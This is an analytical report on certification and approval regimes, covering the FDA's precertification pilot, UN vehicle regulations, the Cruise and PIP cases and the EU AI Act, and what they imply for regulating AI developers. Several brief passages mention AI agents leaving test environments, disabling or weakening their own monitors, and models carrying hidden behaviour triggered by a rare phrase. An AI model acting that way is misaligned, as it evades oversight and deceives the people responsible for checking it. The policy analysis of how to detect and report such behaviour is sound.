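The FDA began with applications it had already reviewed. Its staff wrote a mock appraisal summary, based on public comments and visits to the nine companies, and combined it with selected parts of the old applications. In mid-2019 the FDA reported that reviewers generally thought they could reach a decision from this shorter package. But the summary did not come from a real appraisal, so the exercise could not show whether appraisers can tell a careful company from a careless one.

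Teams of FDA experts then spent three or four days appraising each of several companies in person, and later tried doing more of the work remotely. They also compared mock versions of the lighter review with the traditional one. Every product still went through the normal process. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA acknowledged that reviewers needed varying software documents to reach a comparable result. It had also struggled to identify measures of whether products improved patients' health. It planned further tests on products it had already authorised, but such tests can show whether the lighter review would pass acceptable products, not whether it would stop bad ones.

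The FDA never published a count of the products and appraisals in the pilot. Its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), refers only to "several" in-person appraisals and "few" devices. This is disappointingly little detail from a five-year pilot meant to inform a new system of regulation.

The appraisals supported the complaint about vagueness. The FDA had deliberately started without fixed criteria, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. It collected more than 250 overlapping measures, which companies defined and calculated differently. But it learned more from data on how well a company's processes worked than from the written procedures alone. This supports examining results as well as paperwork, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does only in part.

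The FDA's most important finding was that appraising a company could not replace review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. More work was needed even to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. This undermined the scheme's central promise, that an excellent company could skip the review of some products.

The FDA attributed much of the difficulty to the law. Few products were eligible, because the pilot had only nine companies and used the De Novo procedure, which is open only to new types of device. Conditions set in a De Novo approval also apply to later devices of the same type. If the FDA had required one company to report certain performance data for its sleep monitor, any competitor that later sought approval for a similar monitor would have faced the same requirement, even if it had never joined the pilot. The FDA also could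 not require participants to provide more information than existing law demanded. They volunteered a lot, but in forms that were hard to compare. The agency decided that the scheme was impractical under its existing powers and that a new approach would need legislation.

New powers would have produced more cases and more consistent data, but would not in themselves have shown that appraisals work. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving the idea with more support from Congress. The pilot was too small to refute the idea, but a revived scheme should start with a proper test.

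### From a good developer to a safe product

The whole scheme depended on one of the FDA's stated premises for the pilot, that software will be safe and effective if the company consistently and rigorously applies suitable development processes. The FDA then observed that the participants used such processes, but they were volunteers, and the agency had picked the original nine from a large pool. Without a comparison group of poorly run companies, the pilot could not show how much difference good processes make.

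A real test would have to be much larger. Suppose 10% of products from ordinary companies have a serious fault, compared with 5% from companies that pass an appraisal. Even with a difference that large, a study would need roughly 430 products from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to look equally hard for faults in both groups, because a careful company may report more of its own.

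Even if the inference holds on average, it can fail for a particular product. Suppose an excellent company makes 20 major updates and each has a 98% chance of being safe. The chance that all 20 are safe is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one is unsafe, and an appraisal of the company would not show which.

Some faults also have little to do with how carefully a team works. An app that infers depression from typing speed could have flawless code and still be wrong about most patients if the medical idea behind it is wrong. Only testing the app on patients would reveal this, which is probably why the FDA still wanted to review each product's clinical performance.

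An appraisal is more useful for deciding where reviewers should look. If a company cannot show that it tests its updates, reviewers have good reason to examine its next product closely. In its closing report, the FDA suggested a modest version of this, in which appraisals would shorten product reviews and let reviewers concentrate on clinical evidence, cybersecurity and anything else an appraisal cannot reveal.

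### Approving changes in advance

The problem of frequent updates remained, and the FDA turned to a narrower solution. In December 2022, three months after the pilot closed, Congress expressly authorised the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device submits the plan with its device application. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

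The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the guidance covers AI in general, whereas the draft covered only machine learning. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) says a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

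Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans, and wants to retrain it for two more brands of scanner. In its plan, the company would name the brands, specify the data for retraining, and commit to testing each new version on, say, 1,000 scans not used in training. It would release a version only if it detected at least 92% of strokes. The impact assessment would cover the risk that retraining makes the software worse on the old scanners, and the plan would require a test for that too. A version that passed could go to hospitals without another application. Detecting tumours as well would fall outside the plan, so the company would probably have to apply again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission.

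A change control plan moves the approval back from the company to the product. Under precertification, a company's good record would have counted towards products the FDA had never seen. A change control plan applies to one device, so a company with ten devices needs ten plans, and the FDA can reject a weak one even if it thinks well of the company. The agency also sees the pass marks before the company runs the tests. It still has to trust the company to run the tests honestly, so the quality of the developer still matters, but the trust covers a much narrower set of decisions.

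The drawback is that the manufacturer has to know in advance what it will change. An AI developer could write such a plan for retraining a filter that blocks dangerous requests, because it can specify what the filter should block and how often it may fail. It would be hard to write one for the developer's next general-purpose model, because the developer may discover that model's abilities only after training.

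## Automated driving: a certificate for the maker and an approval for the vehicle

The FDA hoped that appraising a company could replace some reviews of its products, while European vehicle regulators require both a company assessment and a product review. An authority examines how a carmaker manages cybersecurity and issues a certificate. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it attests to a management system, but no authority may approve the company's new types of car without it.

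The rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers cars, lorries, motorcycles and trailers that have at least one electronic control unit. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security vendor VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026.

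### One carmaker, two examinations

Suppose a carmaker has designed a car that receives software updates over the internet. It applies to a national approval authority with a description of its cybersecurity management system and a signed declaration that it has the necessary processes and will maintain them. The authority, or a testing body that works for it, then checks whether the declaration is true.

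The processes must cover finding and ranking risks, testing vehicles, managing suppliers, and detecting and responding to attacks. They must also cover the whole life of a vehicle type, which ends only when nobody drives it any more, so the carmaker has to keep watching for attacks on cars it stopped making years ago.

The company also has less freedom to choose which risks it considers than it would under ISO/IEC 42001. It must consider every threat on the regulation's list, including employees who abuse their access, tampered updates, and attackers who delete event logs or get around monitoring systems. A compulsory list for AI developers could include an agent that leaves its test environment or switches off a monitor. If a developer ignored one of these threats, an auditor could object without having to think of the threat herself.

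If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to three years. Before it can sell the car, the carmaker must also get approval for the vehicle type. It submits the certificate with a risk assessment for that type, the protections it has chosen and the results of its own tests. The authority checks the documents and then tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the carmaker rated as high. For example, it might try to install a forged update.

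The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker skipped a listed threat, tested too little or provided too little information for a proper assessment. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), in which the Italian Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility sets out Italy's methods, has separate procedures for the certificate and the vehicle approval.

Countries that apply the regulation accept one another's approvals, so one lax authority could let badly protected cars into all of them. To guard against this, each authority must tell the others, at least 14 days before its first approval, what methods and minimum levels it will use. The others can comment, and if the authorities cannot agree, a UN working party settles on a common interpretation.

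### When the certificate lapses

The carmaker must report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The authority can re-examine the carmaker at any time. It must withdraw the certificate if the carmaker no longer meets the requirements, and may withdraw it if the yearly reports are inadequate.

Suppose the certificate expires while the electric car is on sale and a second model is waiting for approval. The authority cannot approve the second model until the carmaker has a valid certificate again. For the car already on sale, the expiry counts as a change to its approval. The authority then decides whether the approval remains valid, and may withdraw it if the conditions for granting it no longer hold. Withdrawing the certificate has the same effect as its expiry.

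Sales of existing models therefore don't stop automatically. This is sensible because an automatic ban could halt a factory over late paperwork, and cars already on the road would still need the company's security staff. But the lack of an automatic ban makes the sanction less certain, and an authority may hesitate to stop production at a large national employer.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving

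On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It held two votes because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU countries and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 1958 agreement's 62 members voted, all in favour. A separate Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country can turn into domestic law.

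Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months, so it should take effect in late January 2027. The EU has had narrower rules since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park, and also requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system.

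The new regulations depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the regulations rely more on the company's management system, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests.

The authority audits the safety management system to see how the company controls risk from design to retirement. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would have the authority verify that the company's safety policy sets out who is responsible for safety, gives evidence of commitment and describes how staff take part in a safety culture. A company could quickly write a policy that covers all of this, so a useful audit would also have to look at how the company acts in practice, such as what happened the last time an engineer wanted to delay a release.

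The safety case is a structured argument, made up of claims, reasoning and evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. One claim might be that the car can stop safely if its front camera fails on a motorway. The reasoning might be that its radar is good enough to get the car to the hard shoulder, and the evidence might be 10,000 simulated failures and 50 on a test track. An assessor can challenge each part separately, for instance by asking how many of the simulations included heavy rain.

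The company has to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure for this.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous situations cheaply, but its results are only as accurate as the simulated world. Track tests show whether a real car behaves as the simulation predicted, though only in a few situations. Driving on public roads can reveal situations nobody planned for. The authority also audits the company's list of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Once the vehicle is in use, the company must monitor its performance and report significant safety events.

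Officials are still working out how to apply these rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in October that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some instructions match no requirement. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautioned that they were only a beginning.

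Some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from recognising objects to deciding what to do. Japan warned in October that this can make it hard to see why the car acted as it did, reproduce the behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The same month, the Netherlands proposed adding an AI management system, aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, to the existing systems for safety and security. This would avoid special AI tests for each product and a new approval for each model update. It would save a great deal of work, but it assumes that good processes produce safe updates, and the FDA's pilot failed to show that they do.

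### American self-certification and the Cruise crash

American manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, a kind of supplier's declaration usually called self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate defects afterwards and order recalls. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the American system depends on reports the regulator receives after sale, whereas type approval depends on tests and documents produced before sale. For automated vehicles, a standing federal order requires companies to report certain crashes promptly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that this requirement pushes them to keep good logs.

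In May 2026 the United States still had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may cover safety management systems and safety cases. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members of the 1998 agreement should begin incorporating a global regulation into their own rules once it passes, or explain in writing why they cannot. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that a country can implement the regulation through self-certification. American companies might then have to write safety cases without any authority approving them before the vehicles are sold.

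The best-known test of the American approach involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It accused the company of misrepresenting safety information and said Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that they would stay where they were after such a crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash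 reports. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report.

The American system therefore caught the fault within weeks, and the recall corrected it across the fleet, but only after the car had seriously injured someone. California, unlike the federal government, requires permits for driverless cars, a form of advance approval, but it had granted them to Cruise without discovering the fault.

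No European authority examined Cruise's cars, so nobody knows whether the two-step scheme would have done better. Road tests would probably not have helped. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In a million miles of testing, the chance of seeing at least one such crash is about 10% at the higher rate (1 − e^−0.1) and 1% at the lower.

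A review of the safety case would have been more likely to find the fault. Pulling over was supposed to make the car safer, so an assessor would have had good reason to ask how the car decides whether to move after a collision and what happens if someone is underneath, though she might not have thought to ask. Regulation 185 also requires reports after sale, which can reveal faults the assessor missed if the company reports them honestly.

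### Which parts would work for general AI models

The EU's 2022 rules define the driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. They also define an operating area, the conditions the system was designed for, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. They count a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A general-purpose model has no set task or operating area, and nobody has agreed which human to compare it with. Aviation's learning assurance would not suit it either, because that also requires a set task and operating area.

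The examination of the company hardly depends on any of this. An authority can check whether an AI developer controls access to its models, tests updates and investigates incidents without knowing what customers will ask the models to do. The list of threats to consider can be drawn from past attacks and incidents, as it is for cars.

The legal link between the certificate and the product doesn't depend on these definitions either, but it would have to apply earlier for AI developers. Type approval applies before sale, and a car does little harm to the public while it is still in the factory, but an AI agent can break into another organisation's systems while its developer is still testing it. A law for AI developers would therefore have to require the certificate before they train or test the most capable agents, not just before they sell them. Withdrawing the certificate could stop new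 releases, but it would not recall models that people had already downloaded.

Product approval depends on all three definitions. An assessor cannot judge whether a list of scenarios covers the foreseeable conditions unless the operating area is defined, and a developer can argue that almost any failure rate is acceptable if there is no agreed comparison. A regulator could still apply this step to AI products with a narrow use, such as a customer-service agent that pays refunds. The agent has a specific task and a limited set of tools, and the company can compare its mistakes with those of human staff.

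The regulator could approve a general model against a short list of specific dangers. For example, the developer might claim in its safety case that the model gives a novice no more help in making a weapon than an ordinary search engine does. The search engine would then be the standard of comparison, as the careful human driver is for automated vehicles. The approval would cover only the dangers on the list, and the regulator would need to update the list as models gained new abilities.

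Without any product approval, the scheme would amount to a compulsory ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a government examiner and a fixed list of threats. This would be stricter than today's voluntary certificates, but the authority would still have no test results of its own for the model on sale.

Reporting after release depends partly on an agreed measure of harm. Crashes are easy to recognise, and regulators can also look for earlier signs of danger. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an analysis the European Commission presented in October, which used driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, so given one example of each, it would rate the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time.

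AI developers have no agreed measure like this for general models, but they could still report specific events, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it, leaving its test environment or disabling a monitor. Investigators can establish these events from logs, whether or not anyone was hurt. A rule requiring such reports would have covered the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring.

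Frequent updates would also strain the scheme. Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must notify the authority of every change that affects a vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority decides whether the existing approval still covers it. A carmaker can explain which component it changed, but retraining a general model may alter its behaviour in ways the developer has not yet discovered. The authority would therefore have to repeat at least the most important tests before deciding.

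## European product approval: breast implants and the AI Act

In vehicle type approval, a state authority decides whether a car may go on sale. For most other products that European law regulates, from toys to heart valves, the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies. If the product is risky enough, the manufacturer must first satisfy a notified body, usually a private company. The European Union has chosen this system for AI too. The system's best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while its certificate remained valid.

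### Essential requirements, standards and notified bodies

European product laws once tried to spell out technical details. Since 1985, under the "New Approach", they have mostly set "essential requirements", such as that a device must not endanger patients, and left the details to standards bodies. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

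A manufacturer that follows such a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not follow it must show compliance another way, which is usually slower and less certain.

This division of labour works well for questions such as how much current may leak from a plug, but it is more awkward for AI. A committee that decides how much worse a hiring system may perform for one ethnic group than for another is making a political choice. The Commission has some control over the committees. Its *General FAQ* explains that EU officials attend the meetings without drafting the standards, and that the Commission checks each finished standard against the law. But outsiders have trouble following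 the work, and in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Notified bodies are so called because a national authority examines their competence and independence and then notifies the Commission of them. The manufacturer chooses, hires and pays its notified body. A notified body known for strictness may therefore lose customers to a more lenient one, and experiments with auditors in other industries suggest this risk is real.

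### How PIP kept its certificate

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, as its notified body in 1997. TÜV Rheinland was to assess PIP's quality system and the implant's design file, which specified medical-grade silicone gel. PIP put the approved gel in some implants, but from about 2001 it filled most of them with a much cheaper gel it mixed from industrial ingredients.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years it never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors saw a well-documented process for making implants with the approved gel, but PIP made most of its implants by a different process.

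In 2000 the American FDA inspected PIP's factory because the company wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, and it sent PIP a letter listing serious manufacturing violations. The letter did not concern the silicone gel, so it would not have exposed the fraud, but it was a good reason to examine PIP more closely.

The fraud ended in March 2010, after French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants and inspectors from the national regulator found the unapproved silicone. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reported that some 300,000 women had received the implants. PIP became insolvent, and in 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

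Auditors could have caught PIP much sooner by comparing its purchases with its sales. A company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, two-thirds of its implants must contain something else. An auditor can do this sum in an afternoon without understanding silicone chemistry, and a company would have to forge a supplier's invoices to hide the shortfall.

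Checking purchases against records would also help in ISO/IEC 42001 audits, where the auditor draws her sample from the company's own list of projects. An auditor at an AI developer could compare the computing time the company paid for with the training runs and tests in its records. The company would have to explain a large gap, although the gap would not prove that anyone was hiding a project.

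### Who had to pay

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. According to CMS (2017), a court in Frankenthal found no breach of duty, an appeal court agreed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the European Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body.

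In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply with the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation from one.

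The duty to act on evidence is less demanding than it sounds, because an auditor who never looks at invoices is unlikely to find evidence in them. TÜV Rheinland could fairly reply that its task was to assess a quality system, not to police the manufacturer, and that PIP had deceived it. A general duty to look for fraud would also make every assessment more expensive, including those of honest companies. But this defence is strongest when fraud is hard to detect, and the check of invoices that Schmitt asked for would have been cheap.

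National courts reached different conclusions. The German Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in another patient's case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, but France's highest civil court annulled the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

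A woman with defective implants therefore had to wait a decade or more to learn whether she could recover anything from the certifier, and the answer depended partly on where she sued. This matters for AI because a small developer may, as PIP did, have no money left when the harm comes to light.

### What the 2017 medical-device law changed

The EU replaced its medical-device rules in 2017, and the new regulation has applied since May 2021. It made mandatory several steps that TÜV Rheinland had not taken. Notified bodies must now audit each manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During that visit they must test a sample of finished devices, or a sample from the production process, to check that the factory is making what they approved. For the riskiest class of devices, which includes breast implants, they must also check essential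 materials and, where appropriate, whether the quantities of material that came in match the number of devices that went out.

A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National authorities and the Commission also jointly examine the notified bodies, which makes it harder for a lenient national authority to protect a weak notified body.

These rules address the PIP case well, and the comparison of quantities fits it almost exactly. But the unannounced visits could be more frequent, since PIP would have faced about two in a decade at the minimum rate. The manufacturer also still chooses and pays the notified body.

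### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this product-safety method to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. It must arrange a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market.

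| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| A system in any Annex III area except biometrics, such as one that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| A biometric system, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| A biometric system in other cases | A notified body |
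| A biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities that needs an outside assessment | A public authority acting as the notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |

Self-assessment under Annex VI requires three checks. The provider verifies that its quality-management system meets the requirements of Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Finally, it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If the system passes all three checks, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with European rules. No outsider has to see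 the documentation before the system goes on sale, although authorities can demand it afterwards.

Legislators limited outside assessment in the AI Act partly because product certifiers had little experience with AI risks. That was a fair description of the market in 2024, and requiring certifiers to examine systems they could not judge would have achieved little. But relying on a supplier's own declaration is safest where a fault would do little harm, and a biased hiring system can harm thousands of applicants before anyone has seen enough cases to notice the bias. In place of outside assessment, the Act relies on fines and withdrawal from the market, which only work if somebody discovers the fault.

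The 2026 amendments make clear that including AI in a regulated product does not by itself require assessment by a notified body. If the product's own law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess the product themselves, they may still do so, but only if they have also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements.

### What a notified body may examine

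A notified body follows the European Commission's *Annex VII* and examines both the company and the AI system. The provider submits its quality-management documents, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. It must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so that it cannot collect several opinions and keep the best.

To assess a particular system, the notified body first examines the technical documentation. It has a right to full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant, but only as far as its task requires. The provider can give this access remotely. The notified body may ask for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own, which is a stronger rule than the one TÜV Rheinland worked under.

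A notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only as a last resort. It has to make a reasoned request and show that it has tried all other reasonable means of checking compliance and found them insufficient. Access is also subject to trade secret law. This order of steps suits many systems, because an assessor can measure error rates by running test cases, but it is less suited to finding hidden behaviour. If a model behaves properly except when a rare phrase appears in its input, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the phrase, and the assessor would have no grounds for arguing that the tests were insufficient.

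If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. If the system fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons, and if the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. As with the FDA's change control plans, a provider whose system keeps learning after sale can describe the expected changes at the first assessment and avoid a new assessment for each change.

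After certification, the notified body carries out "periodic audits" of the quality system. It may visit the sites where the provider designs and tests its systems, and retest the certified systems. But Annex VII sets no minimum number of audits and does not require any to be unannounced. An AI company could therefore get the same advance warning that PIP did, even though the EU corrected this weakness for medical devices seven years before it adopted the AI Act.

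### An emotion recognition system assesses well

The most detailed public account of a self-assessment for this kind of system is *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), which assesses an art installation called RIOT. A webcam records a visitor's face as she watches a film, and software guesses whether she is angry, afraid, calm or surprised. The film then changes according to that guess. Emotion recognition counts as biometric. The EU has banned it in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, but it is otherwise legal.

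No harmonised standards were available, so the researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six aspects of trustworthiness. The researchers assessed reliability and fairness but did not have time to assess other aspects that carried a similar risk.

The original software was no longer in use, so the researchers rebuilt it. The rebuilt model chose the right emotion about 54% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, but on average it gave only about 27% probability to the emotion it chose. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.386. The model was therefore spreading its probabilities almost evenly over all four emotions. The existing documentation listed only accuracy, so an auditor who read it without running the model would have missed this.

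The original training data had no information about people's age, sex or race, so nobody could check the system for bias. The researchers added a third collection of photographs, used another AI tool to help label the people in them, and trained a larger model. They then repeated the assessment.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
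| Entropy (maximum 1.386) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not measured | 3.6 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.9 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 46% |

The improved model passed on both aspects. Its accuracy exceeded the assessment's 60% minimum, and the researchers judged the gaps between the sexes and between racial groups acceptable. The work produced a better system, and Autischer and colleagues make a good case that a structured list of questions is useful while a team can still change its product. But the two accuracy figures come from different mixtures of photographs, so they do not measure the improvement exactly.

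The pass is less convincing than the improvement. The model was wrong more than half the time for people aged 70 or over, but right at least 68% of the time for everyone else. The researchers could not find more photographs of older people, and they accepted the gap because older people were not the installation's main audience. They disclosed the gap and wrote that it would have to be fixed for other uses. A company with a launch date might reason the same way about a product that matters more, and under self-assessment nobody outside the company has to agree before the product goes on sale.

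If 79% is the new model's average confidence over all its answers, the model is overconfident, because only 68% of those answers are correct. The original model was underconfident. An independent assessor would probably have asked about this change, since an overconfident system can mislead its users more than an underconfident one.

A notified body following Annex VII could have requested the results by age, inspected the photographs and tested the model on its own pictures of older people. None of this requires access to the model's parameters. If the body decided that the training data did not represent the people who would use the system, it would have had to refuse the certificate until the researchers retrained the model.

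The researchers point out that their exercise does not amount to legal compliance. Because the system is biometric, they could not currently use self-assessment anyway. Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, providers of such systems can self-assess only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the act's technical requirements, and no such standards are yet in place.

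### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity comes only from standards whose references the EU has published in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them, so a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not count as proof of compliance with the Act.

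There are good reasons for leaving ISO/IEC 42001 out. It lets a company set its own objectives and decide which risks are acceptable, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights whatever the company's objectives are. BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, compared the standard with the quality-management duties in Article 17 of the act. It found nothing in the standard on a strategy for legal compliance, reporting serious incidents to authorities under the act, or communicating with authorities and notified bodies. It found partial coverage of data and testing, but a company can choose which of those controls to apply.

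The European standards bodies therefore wrote a separate standard for quality management under the AI Act. The draft, prEN 18286, became EN 18286:2026 in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control of the whole life cycle, intended to help providers show compliance with Article 17. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal in October, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard.

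EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, and a provider can follow it and still sell a system that fails the requirements on accuracy or data. CEN-CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong. Article 40 is also awkwardly worded for a standard of this kind. Its first paragraph, which creates the presumption of conformity, covers the technical requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of general-purpose model providers, but not the section that contains Article 17. A passage that the EU added in July 2026 mentions a presumption of conformity with that section, but only where it requires the Commission to request further standards that cover the AI Act together with other product laws. A court may have to decide how much protection the citation gives.

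A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its existing work, including its internal audits, risk records and document control. It would need to add the legal duties and apply them to each high-risk system it sells.

### The high-risk rules in late 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. In October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the act, and standards on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects were still in development.

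In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules will now apply to systems in the Annex III areas from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In the regulation, the EU attributes the delay to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements.

The Commission wanted the start date to depend on a decision that the standards and other tools were ready (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The member states and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates, which are easier to plan for and remove an incentive to delay the standards. But with fixed dates, the rules could take effect before the standards exist, in which case every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body.

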